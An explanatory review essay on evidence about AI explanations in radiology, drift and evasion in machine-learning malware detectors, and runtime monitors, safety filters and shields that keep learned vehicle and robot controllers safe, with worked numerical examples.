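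### A closer look at the radiologist trial

The largest apparent benefit comes from a trial of written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

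| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases GPT-4 got right | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it and its explanation were wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right but its explanation was wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |

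Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. But when GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it also got one more case right than with the single diagnosis, and three more than with the first answer on the list. Radiologists in that group therefore received better advice as well as a different explanation.

By a rough calculation, better advice could explain a good part of the step-by-step group's 7.2-point lead over the single-diagnosis group and nearly all of its 9.7-point lead over the list group. Suppose radiologists get a case right 90% of the time with correct advice and 30% of the time with wrong advice. Correct advice on one more case in 20 would then raise their average by 3 points, and correct advice on three more would raise it by 9.

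Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in two ways and got different results. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still did better than the others. When they kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong, it had no significant advantage. They point out that this second test excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. It also uses fewer cases, so it could miss a modest benefit. GPT-4 made its errors on different cases in different formats, and the regression's general adjustment for correctness may not capture how hard each case was. The trial therefore doesn't establish how much the reasoning itself helped.

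The third row of the table gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave GPT-4's answer about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. The reasoning appears to help only when compared with the list of five diagnoses, where 80% of radiologists gave the wrong first answer. Some of that difference may come from the cases, because GPT-4 made seven errors in the list format and four in the step-by-step format, and some wrong answers are more convincing than others.

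The last row is also concerning because radiologists agreed with a correct diagnosis 94% of the time even when the reasoning behind it was wrong. They may have reached the diagnosis on their own, in which case the wrong reasoning did no harm. But the result suggests that a wrong explanation doesn't reliably make doctors suspicious, and a model that is right for the wrong reasons is the kind most likely to fail at a new hospital. The trial also didn't test whether GPT-4's written reasoning faithfully described how it reached its answers.

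GPT-4 was released in 2023, and newer models make fewer diagnostic errors, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Better accuracy could make explanations less necessary in familiar conditions. It could also make doctors less careful, because they have less reason to read a model's reasoning after seeing it be right many times.

Single-session trials can't measure that change in behaviour. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) followed it for three months in a simulation at two UK hospital trusts. Over ten sessions, four readers at each trust accepted or rejected AI findings on chest X-rays. Agreement with the AI stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other.

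The researchers, some of whom work for the company that makes the monitoring platform, suggest that the rise may reflect *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The doctors might equally have learned when the AI was reliable. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't measure whether the findings they accepted were correct. A hospital could test for automation bias by mixing in some X-rays with a known diagnosis and a deliberately wrong AI finding, then checking whether its doctors reject fewer of these wrong findings over time.

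## How do security models cope when attackers change their methods?

Malware authors alter their programs to get past detectors, whereas patients don't alter their scans to fool a diagnostic model. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that malware developers often submit draft programs to public scanning services and revise the code until no scanner flags it. A detector therefore helps to cause the next distribution shift, because attackers have a reason to abandon any method it catches.

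Some changes in malware would happen even if attackers weren't trying to evade detection. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) distinguishes deliberate evasion from bug fixes, new functions, and changes in the compilers and libraries that malware developers use. Security papers often call all of these changes concept drift. Strictly, concept drift means that the correct label for the same input changes, whereas a new kind of malware is usually just a new input. But attackers can also cause concept drift in the strict sense by imitating harmless software. For example, if a detector uses only a file's size and the functions it imports, and an attacker copies both from a popular photo editor, an input that used to be harmless may now be malicious.

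Correct labels also arrive late. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) labelled Android apps with VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through many antivirus programs. They counted an app as malware if at least four programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out the apps in between. Earlier research they cite found that these verdicts take about a year to settle. A team that waits for reliable labels therefore trains on attacks that are about a year old, and will still label malware as harmless if it evades every scanner.

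Intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, can avoid part of the problem by learning only from normal traffic and flagging anything unusual. Han, Wang and colleagues describe this approach as immune to changes in abnormal behaviour. These detectors can still make mistakes when normal behaviour changes, for instance when an office moves its phone calls onto the network and every call looks like an anomaly.

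### Tests that respect time

When researchers mix files from several years and split them at random into training and test sets, they may train a detector on malware from 2016 and test it on malware from 2015. That detector should do well, but nobody could have had it in 2015. Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect of such splits with 129,728 Android apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malware. They tested two published detectors, DREBIN, which adds up weights for features of an app's code, and MaMaDroid, which uses patterns in how an app's functions call one another.

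The table gives F1 scores, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged apps that are malware and R is the share of malware that the detector flags.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Random splits inflate the score because malware comes in *families*, groups of closely related programs. The researchers divided the apps into ten parts and tested the detector on each part after training it on the other nine. If a family has three members, the chance that all three land in the same part is about 1 in 100, so the detector has nearly always trained on a relative of the app it is tested on. In real use, the first member of a new family has no relatives in the training data. Some of the drop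 may also come from having less training data, since the random split trains on nine tenths of three years' apps and the dated test trains on only one year's.

In the middle row, a detector can take a shortcut. If the harmless apps are newer than the malware, it can tell them apart by looking for a function that Android introduced after the malware was written.

An unrealistic share of malware can also hide the problem. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in training and testing, even the time-ordered test gave scores of 0.94 and 0.96. But a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on that test set, because 90% of its alarms would be right and it would miss no malware. With 10% malware, the same program would score 0.18.

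A time-respecting test needs every training file to be older than every test file, harmless and malicious test files from the same period, and a realistic proportion of malware. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, adopt these rules in a test plan for Windows malware and also forbid using the test period to choose any settings. Because half the test files in their main dataset, EMBER2024, are malware, they plan to repeat the analysis at more realistic ratios, including one malicious file for every 55 harmless ones, which is close to what company computers encounter.

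Researchers should also report results for each period separately, because an average can hide a recent decline. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the Android study, found that classifiers may not remain consistent over time even with retraining.

### Flagging programs from unknown families

A model that sorts malware into known families will assign the first sample from a new family to one of the known ones, so analysts need a warning when a sample fits none of them. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that gives this warning and explains it.

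CADE first trains a network to turn each file's features into a short list of numbers, which acts as the file's position on a map. Training penalises the network for placing files from the same family far apart or files from different families close together. The centre of a family is the average position of its training files.

CADE then measures a new file's distance d from each centre and compares it with m, the median distance of that family's own training files. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) gives the score as

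A = |d − m| / (b × m)

where b is a fixed constant. Take b as 1 for simplicity, and suppose one family has a median distance of 2 and another has a median of 6. A file at a distance of 12 from both centres scores 5 for the compact family and only 1 for the spread-out one, so it could plausibly belong to the second. A file at a distance of 30 scores 14 and 4. With a threshold of 3, CADE would flag only the second file, because it is far from both families.

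CADE explains the warning by looking for a small set of features that account for the distance. It swaps some of the file's features for those of a typical member of the nearest family, and searches for the swaps that bring the file closest to that family's centre. If changing two permissions cuts the distance from 30 to 7, an analyst knows which part of the program to read first.

CADE's explanation covers its distance measure but not the malware classifier, which is a separate model. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) criticises this separation because the distance may ignore a change that matters to the classifier. The same work, under its later title *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024), proposes a detector that also learns to recognise malware behaviours.

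Yang and colleagues limit their claims to previously unseen families. A known family that changes a little each month might stay within the threshold while the classifier gets steadily worse at recognising it. Researchers have also begun to study attacks on drift detectors, so a team can't assume that nothing has changed just because the detector raises no alerts.

### Comparing the rules of successive periods

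Another way to find a change is to train a readable model on each period and compare the models' rules. Kalný and colleagues did this with *decision trees*, which classify a file through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each path through a tree is a rule. To compare two trees, they divided one point among the conditions in each rule, then calculated each feature's share of the tree's total points.

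Suppose the tree for January and February has two rules for a malware family. One requires random-looking bytes and an import from library A, and the other requires only random-looking bytes. Random-looking bytes get 1.5 points out of 2, or 75%, and library A gets 25%. In the next tree, an unusual section in the file replaces random-looking bytes in both rules, so the unusual section gets 75% and random-looking bytes get zero. An analyst might suspect that the malware's authors have stopped encrypting their code.

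The researchers used about 434,000 Windows files from the six largest malware families in EMBER2024. They kept only 10 of the dataset's 2,568 features and limited each tree to six levels of questions so that people could read the rules. They checked whether the similarity between the rules from consecutive periods predicted how accuracy would change in the following period.

When the trees were used to distinguish one malware family from another over two-month periods, the average correlation was 0.42. Transcendent, an older method that tracks how many predictions look unreliable compared with earlier cases, averaged 0.23. Neither method was better for every family, and Kalný and colleagues suggest combining them.

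This is weak evidence that the rules are a better warning sign. EMBER2024 covers about 16 months, which allows at most seven comparisons between consecutive two-month periods for each family. With so few, two unrelated quantities will have a correlation stronger than 0.4, positive or negative, more than a third of the time. The correlation was positive for all six families, which is more encouraging. But it ranged from 0.09 to 0.81, and 0.42 was the best result among several ways of comparing rules.

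The method also did worse at the more common task of separating malware from harmless files. On that task, one measure of change in the rules correlated at 0.80 with the change in accuracy for one family and at −0.85 for another, so a security team that saw the rules change would not know whether to expect better or worse performance. The method's main advantage is that people can read what changed, but it does not reduce the amount of labelling needed, because every new tree needs labelled files from its own period.

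### Retraining when the data change

Retraining on a fixed schedule wastes effort when little has changed and can come too late after a large change. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) tested whether a drift detector could choose better times to retrain. They arranged 23,190 programs from five Android malware families by date, in batches of 50, and trained models to tell one family from another.

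Their best detector was a *one-class support vector machine*, which draws a boundary around most of the programs in a batch without using labels. It then applies the same boundary to the next batch and compares the ratio of programs outside to programs inside for the two batches. For example, if 5 of 50 programs fall outside in one batch and 20 of 50 in the next, the ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.67. If the difference exceeds a chosen threshold, the classifier is due for retraining.

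The table gives the results for a small neural network, the classifier that did best with regular retraining. The other two triggers were a two-sample test on consecutive batches and a change in how well the programs form clusters.

| When the model was retrained | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | 100% |
| When the one-class detector raised an alarm | 94.9% | More than 65% |
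| When the clusters changed | 94.8% | About 58% |
| When the two-sample test raised an alarm | 93.8% | About 69% |
| After every batch | 96.7% | 0% |

Retraining only when the one-class detector raised an alarm achieved almost 90% of the improvement from constant retraining, with about a third as many retrainings. Each new model trained on 30 programs from the changing family. If a team labelled programs only after an alarm, it would need about 1,050 labels for that family over 100 batches, instead of 3,000.

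But the experiment doesn't show that the alarms were better timed than a simple schedule. The researchers compared them with retraining after every batch, not after every third batch, which would have taken about as much work as following the alarms. If accuracy falls gradually, retraining after every third batch might do equally well.

The conditions were also easier than those a security team would face. Berruz Chungata and colleagues sorted the programs by family before looking for changes, whereas new files normally arrive unlabelled and mixed together. They chose the classifiers' settings using the test data, because the batches were too small to set aside separate data for this, and they describe the results as an upper bound. Each new model trained on the first 30 programs of a batch and was immediately available for the last 20. When labels take months to settle, the old model would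 keep making the same errors in the meantime.

### Behaviour rules written by a language model

If attackers can change how a file looks more easily than what it does, a detector based on behaviour should stay accurate for longer. Saul and colleagues tested this idea on Windows programs using *sandbox reports*, which record what a program does in an isolated environment. A report might list the files the program deleted and the servers it contacted.

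The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the reports for 4,307 malicious programs and asked it to write a detection rule for each suspicious behaviour. It wrote 13,998 rules. The researchers kept 8,648 of them, discarding any rule that failed to match the program it came from or that flagged any of 7,006 harmless programs. One discarded rule, written to detect changes to a computer's internet proxy settings, flagged 158 of the harmless programs.

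That check matters because Gemini flagged too many harmless programs on its own. When it classified 1,000 reports directly, it caught 96% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. With one malicious file for every 55 harmless ones, five out of six of its alarms would be false. The filtered rules, used alone, never flagged more than 3.5% of harmless programs in any month.

The full system, Trident, takes a majority vote among the rules, Gemini's direct verdict and a conventional classifier. The conventional classifier uses only *static features*, which a program can extract without running the file. All training files came from September 2019 or earlier, and the test files came from the following 12 months.

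| Detector | Malware caught | Harmless files flagged | F1 | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static classifier, trained once | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 | None |
| Static classifier, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 | 1% of each month's files |
| Rules, with Gemini deciding unclear cases | 93.6% | 0.24% | 0.966 | None |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 | None |

The averages don't show that the static classifier did slightly better than the rules for the first eight months. After a year, its F1 score had fallen to about 0.91, while Trident's stayed near 0.975. In the last two months, the static classifier missed about 15% of malware even from families in its training data, compared with 3% to 6% for the rules. Trident's advantage over monthly retraining is small, so its main benefit is that it needed no new labels. Labelling 1% of a month's files takes only about 66 labels in this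 dataset. But Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025, and labelling 1% of those would take 45,000 labels a day.

Running a program in a sandbox can also take five minutes or more, so checking 4.5 million files a day would keep about 15,600 sandboxes busy around the clock. Saul and colleagues suggest that other tools should handle the easy cases first. Some malware detects the sandbox and hides its behaviour, and some crashes before doing anything. The rules missed many of these programs because their sandbox reports were nearly empty, so the static classifier still helps.

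Gemini may also have learned about these malware families during its training, since the files date from 2019 and 2020 and its training data run to January 2025. To check, the researchers wrote new rules from 4,307 malicious programs first recorded in 2026 and tested them on another 589. The rules caught 93.9%, about the same as before. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation, but the researchers don't say they split the programs by date, and they chose them to represent as many families as possible, so many test programs probably had relatives in the training set. The check also included no new harmless programs, so it can't show how many false alarms the rules would raise today.

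Behavioural data alone don't prevent shortcuts. Saul and colleagues cite a sandbox dataset in which the word "Spotify" appeared in 3% of the reports, all of them for malware, so an ordinary classifier could learn to treat the word as a sign of malware. They suggest that a language model would avoid this error because it has learned that Spotify is a music service. This knowledge may partly explain why its rules lasted longer than other behaviour-based classifiers in their tests.

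### Do explanations help attackers?

Attackers can change a model's explanations as well as its answers. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) altered the inputs of two small neural networks to cause more errors. One network detected phishing websites in a dataset of 11,000 web addresses, and the other detected intrusions in 175,000 network records. The simpler of their two attacks cut the phishing model's accuracy from 91% to about 30%.

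They also measured how far each feature's Shapley value shifted under attack, using 256 examples from each dataset. In the phishing model, the features that most influenced its errors also tended to have the attributions that shifted most. Some of this overlap is expected because, in a linear model, the same change in an input shifts its attribution more when the feature has a larger weight. The result means that explanations are least stable for the features an analyst would look at first, but it doesn't show that they have a separate weakness.

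The study's robustness figures are less reliable. The ten-step attack should have been stronger than the simple one but did less damage, probably because its steps were so small that together they could move a feature only a third as far. After adversarial training, the intrusion model's average accuracy under the ten-step attack was reportedly 92%, although its accuracy with no attack was only 73%. The attack could also change every feature independently, which the researchers describe as a worst case, whereas a real phishing page has to keep working after the changes.

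Whether explanations help defenders more than attackers depends partly on who can see them. An attribution gives an attacker a list of features to try changing, whereas an attacker who sees only the verdict has to guess which change might reverse it. Attackers can already test their programs on public scanning services, and they would learn more from each test if the services explained their verdicts. A company can avoid most of this risk by showing explanations only to its own analysts, but this is harder if it installs readable rules on its customers' computers.

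The harm from disclosing a detector's rules depends partly on how hard the features are to change. An attacker who learns that a detector relies on file size may get past it by adding meaningless data. If the detector relies on how a program hides its files or restarts itself with the computer, the attacker has to find another way to do the same thing. Saul and colleagues argue that such techniques change more slowly than static features. Disclosing a behaviour rule should therefore do less damage than disclosing a static one, though their study didn't test attackers who had seen the rules.

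Even when defenders keep explanations private, an attacker may be able to forge one. A malicious file could produce an attribution that highlights only ordinary features, and a busy analyst might dismiss the file. Alharbi and Syed cite research on such forgeries, and another study in which an attack changed the attributions but not the model's answer. They conclude that an explanation should guide an inspection but not count as evidence.

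They plan to check the features in each explanation against documented malware behaviours. They acknowledge that agreement would show only that an explanation is plausible, and they haven't yet reported any results. Saul and colleagues describe Trident as easier for analysts to review, but they didn't measure whether analysts made better decisions with it. The clearest benefit to defenders so far comes from turning explanations into rules and testing the rules on harmless files. This exposed thousands of bad rules before the system went into use, without relying on an analyst to notice that an explanation looked wrong.

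## How can a conventional controller keep a learned one safe?

Control engineers can check a learned controller's actions without knowing how it chose them, just as Trident's developers could test Gemini's detection rules without knowing how Gemini had arrived at them. While a car or robot is running, a *runtime monitor* checks each action the learned controller proposes. If the action could lead to an accident, a simpler *fallback controller* takes over.

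### The Simplex architecture

"Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, set out the idea. His doctoral student Crenshaw (2008) summarised it as a way to get one algorithm's features without giving up another's safety. Sha later explained it with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove that a fast one is. They can still use the fast program if they allow it only to rearrange the list and then check that the result is in order, which takes a single pass. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

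A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because a monitor often can't tell whether a command is right. Sha instead has the monitor check whether the machine would still be recoverable after the command. The monitor rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and accepts all others, including clumsy ones. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on control laws from the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the second can handle.

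This design is called the *Simplex architecture*. It relies on distinguishing two sets of states, where a state describes the machine at one moment, including things like its position and speed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety limit, and *recoverable* if the fallback controller can keep the machine within the limits from that state on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

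### When the monitor has to switch

Suppose a car's fallback controller simply brakes. If the car travels at speed v, takes time t to start braking and then slows at a rate a, its stopping distance is

D = vt + v²/(2a)

At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance D is 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres. The state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least that far away.

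The monitor has to switch before the car leaves the recoverable set, so it checks where each proposed action would take the car. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and the car is 28 metres from a stationary lorry. If the learned controller proposes holding the car's current speed, the car will be 26.5 metres away at the next check and will need 26.25 metres to stop, so the monitor accepts the action. If the controller proposes accelerating at 3 m/s², the car will be about 26.5 metres away but will need almost 27.2 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the action and the fallback controller brakes.

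Hobbs and colleagues show why this works for any learned controller. The car starts in a recoverable state. At each check, the monitor either accepts an action that leads to another recoverable state or switches to the fallback controller, which by definition keeps the car in recoverable states. The car therefore never leaves the recoverable set, however the learned controller chooses its actions. As long as the monitor measures distance and speed correctly, it would reject an unsafe acceleration whether the cause was reliance on a shortcut, an error in fog, or an attacker's tampering.

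For this one guarantee, engineers don't have to explain or verify the learned controller, or repeat the proof after retraining it. Stress tests, however, do need repeating after each retraining, as D'Amour and colleagues' results imply. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a Simplex layer around vehicles and drones that use large pretrained models, because formal verification scales poorly to such models. The paper is a research agenda, so the proposal still needs testing.

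The monitor also has to decide when to return control to the learned controller. If it does this as soon as the car is just inside the recoverable set, the learned controller may repeat its mistake and the car may switch repeatedly between the two controllers. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor waits until the fallback controller has had time to stabilise the vehicle.

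### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only the property the monitor checks. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car whose planner sometimes skipped a required checkpoint, entered a restricted area or used up its fuel budget. Over 108 simulated drives, the car completed its mission 44% of the time, both without a monitor and with a Simplex monitor that checked driving safety. The Simplex monitor detected none of the mission faults, because a car can skip a checkpoint without coming close to a collision. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could complete its mission raised the success rate to 73%.

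The same limit could matter in a freeway work zone, where a monitor that checked only for collisions would let a car drive into an empty closed lane. Engineers can add a rule against entering closed lanes, but only if they anticipate the problem.

Hobbs and colleagues say that even with this kind of protection, engineers should still have some confidence in the learned controller. If the learned controller constantly proposed dangerous actions, the fallback controller would do most of the driving, and the car might be safe but not very useful.

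The monitor and fallback controller also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all the programs share an operating system that crashes, the car loses its protection. Sha therefore requires engineers to prove that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault they have allowed for.

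### A fallback set for dry roads

The fallback controller can also fail when conditions change. On a wet road, the car in the braking example might slow at only 3 m/s². Stopping from 15 m/s would then take 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres, but a monitor set for dry roads would still wait until the obstacle was 26.25 metres away. The car would travel 7.5 metres before braking and have 18.75 metres left. Its speed on reaching the obstacle would be

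√(15² − 2 × 3 × 18.75) = √112.5 ≈ 10.6 m/s

or about 38 km/h. The monitor and the fallback controller would both have worked exactly as designed. The learned controller might even have slowed down for the rain by itself, in which case the car would have depended on the part that nobody had verified.

Damage to the machine can have the same effect. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system moves, so a Simplex design made for the intact system may not work for the damaged one. For example, worn brake pads would lengthen the stopping distance much as rain does.

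But this kind of assumption is much easier to find than a shortcut in a neural network. The braking rate appears in the formula as a single number, so an engineer can see before it rains that the guarantee depends on it. She could set the monitor for wet roads all the time, but this would slow the car even when the road is dry. With 26.25 metres of clear road ahead, the car could travel at 15 m/s under the dry setting but only about 11 m/s (40 km/h) under the wet one.

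### Safety filters

A Simplex monitor accepts an action or replaces it completely. A *safety filter* instead changes the action as little as possible. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, h(x), which measures how much safety margin the state x has left. The state counts as safe when h(x) ≥ 0. The filter then limits how fast the margin can shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. A common choice is to multiply h by a constant, also written α. The margin can then shrink quickly when it is large but must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. When it reaches zero, it can't shrink at all, so a state that starts safe stays safe.

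At each moment, the filter looks for the nearest permitted action. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard form:

u* = argmin over u in U of ‖u − u_nom‖²

subject to ∇h(x)ᵀ[f(x) + B(x)u] ≥ −αh(x)

The learned controller outputs the proposed action u_nom, and U contains the actions the machine can physically carry out. f(x) describes how the state would change with no action, and B(x) describes the effect of the action. The left side of the condition is dh/dt written out. The optimization problem is a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that computers can solve quickly.

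For the braking car, ignore the half-second delay and let h = d − v²/12, where d is the distance to a stationary obstacle and v²/12 is the braking distance at 6 m/s². If u is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − vu/6, and the condition becomes

u ≤ 6(αh/v − 1)

The table shows what happens at 15 m/s with α = 1 per second if the learned controller proposes to hold its speed. Negative numbers mean braking.

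| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration the filter permits | Filter's action | Simplex action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41.25 m | 22.5 m | 3 m/s² | 0 | 0 |
| 33.75 m | 15 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26.25 m | 7.5 m | −3 m/s² | −3 m/s² | 0 |
| 18.75 m | 0 | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

The filter starts braking gently well before hard braking is needed, while the Simplex monitor intervenes only when it must brake as hard as possible. Engineers can adjust when the filter starts braking, and how abruptly, by choosing α. With α = 2, the filter would let the car hold its speed until the obstacle was 26.25 metres away, then brake more abruptly. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a similar setting to move a filter between early, gentle intervention and late intervention.

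The main difficulty is finding a suitable h. Distance alone wouldn't work for the car, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. The function has to account for everything that affects whether the machine can still avoid harm. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* describes constructing such a function by hand as generally difficult.

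The quadratic program can also have no solution. Suppose the obstacle ahead requires the car to brake at 5 m/s² or more, but a lorry close behind makes braking at more than 3 m/s² unsafe. No action satisfies both conditions, so engineers must decide beforehand what the car should do. For systems with fairly simple equations, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the states in which a solution exists.

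A filter can keep a robot safe and still prevent it from completing its task. If the robot's goal is directly behind a pillar and its controller keeps directing it straight ahead, the filter may stop the robot permanently in front of the pillar. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses this problem, along with cases where the filtered system circles forever or drifts away without limit.

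Errors in the equations also weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that a filter can still keep a system under disturbances within a set somewhat larger than the safe one. For example, if α = 1 per second and the margin shrinks up to 0.5 m/s faster than the filter's limit allows, the car could end up as much as 0.5 metres past the boundary. An engineer who knew the size of the error could add that distance to the margin in advance.

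### Shields that enforce a logical rule

Some safety requirements concern the order of events rather than distances. A *shield* blocks actions that would break a rule written in *temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, a rule for school buses could be

□[(stopped ∧ flashing) → ○ stopped]

The square means "always", ∧ means "and", and the circle means "at the next step". So whenever the car has stopped for a bus with flashing lights, it must still be stopped one step later. A shield with this rule would have kept Waymo's waiting cars from driving on too early, if the system recognised the flashing lights. It might also have left a car blocking an ambulance, unless engineers had written an exception.

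A shield sometimes has to block an action because it could lead to a rule violation several steps later. Suppose a robot must never be on a railway crossing when a train arrives, and the warning lights come on three seconds before each train. If the robot crosses in two seconds, the shield can let it start whenever the lights are off. If it needs four seconds, the lights could come on just after it starts and the train could arrive before it finishes, so the shield has to block every attempt. A program can work this out in advance by checking which actions remain safe whatever the train does.

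*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build shields automatically from such rules. Like a Simplex monitor, a shield doesn't depend on the details of the learning algorithm, but it needs at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe, such as how long the robot takes to cross. In most of the paper's experiments, using the shield during training also improved the controller's learning. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which a shield replaces a network's chosen action with a right turn to keep the network within the rules.

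### How the three designs compare

| | Simplex | Safety filter | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Replaces the learned controller until the machine recovers | Makes the smallest change that meets the condition | Replaces only the actions that could break the rule |
| Computation in use | Predicts the next state and checks whether it is recoverable | Solves an optimisation problem at every step | Usually looks up the permitted actions |
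| What engineers must know | A reliable fallback controller and the states it can recover from | How actions change the state, and a valid function h | A precise rule and a simplified model of the surroundings |

Simplex suits a machine that already has a trusted controller, such as an aircraft with an older autopilot. Filters suit machines that move smoothly and whose equations of motion are well understood, and shields suit systems with a small number of distinct states and actions. Most of a shield's computation happens beforehand, and it grows quickly with the number of states. The problem a filter solves can become much harder if the machine's response to an action doesn't fit the standard form above.

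Researchers disagree about which design gives smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues warn that Simplex can cause *chatter*, rapid switching that wears out machinery, and say that filters avoid it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) cites chatter as a weakness of filters. Both can be right, because a filter's output changes smoothly if its equations and measurements are accurate, but a noisy sensor can keep turning the restriction on and off when the system is near the boundary.

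### A robot with two fallback controllers

Jäger and colleagues tested Simplex on a wheeled robot designed for pavement deliveries, which had to stay within one metre of its path. They used two fallback controllers, both of which steer towards a point further along the path. The slow one, with a design speed of 1 m/s, could recover from more states, and the fast one, with a design speed of 1.5 m/s, usually recovered sooner. The monitor could use either and switch between them during a recovery.

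For the main tests, the researchers copied a fallback controller, planted a fault in the copy, and used it as the unverified controller. In the first simulations, they reversed its steering for three seconds, so it turned left when it should have turned right. They ran 4,000 simulations with the same equations they had used to calculate the recoverable states. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path, even though the monitor looked only one step (0.05 seconds) ahead.

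The real robot did much worse with the same setting. The researchers drove it around circular paths and injected faults at random times. The table combines the results for three path curvatures, and its last three columns give the largest distance from the path.

| Look-ahead | Times a fallback took over | Times the robot broke the 1 m limit | Slow fallback | Fast fallback | Both available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
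| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m | 9.5 m | 10.8 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 1.7 m | 2.3 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, so the robot took longer to recover than the proof assumed. This is the same kind of failure as the car on a wet road. A longer look-ahead makes the monitor switch earlier, which gives the robot more room.

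With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, the robot kept within the limit every time. But the researchers found that setting by trial, and their proof doesn't cover it. Seventy successful recoveries are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. A slippery pavement might require a longer look-ahead. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip and motor delays to the equations so that engineers could calculate the look-ahead.

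The researchers also tried a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. In three runs on an outdoor track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Away from the start and end of the track, a fallback controller took over about once per run, for roughly a second. These runs show that the design can work with a learned controller, but they are a much weaker test than the planted faults because there were only three and the network mostly drove well.

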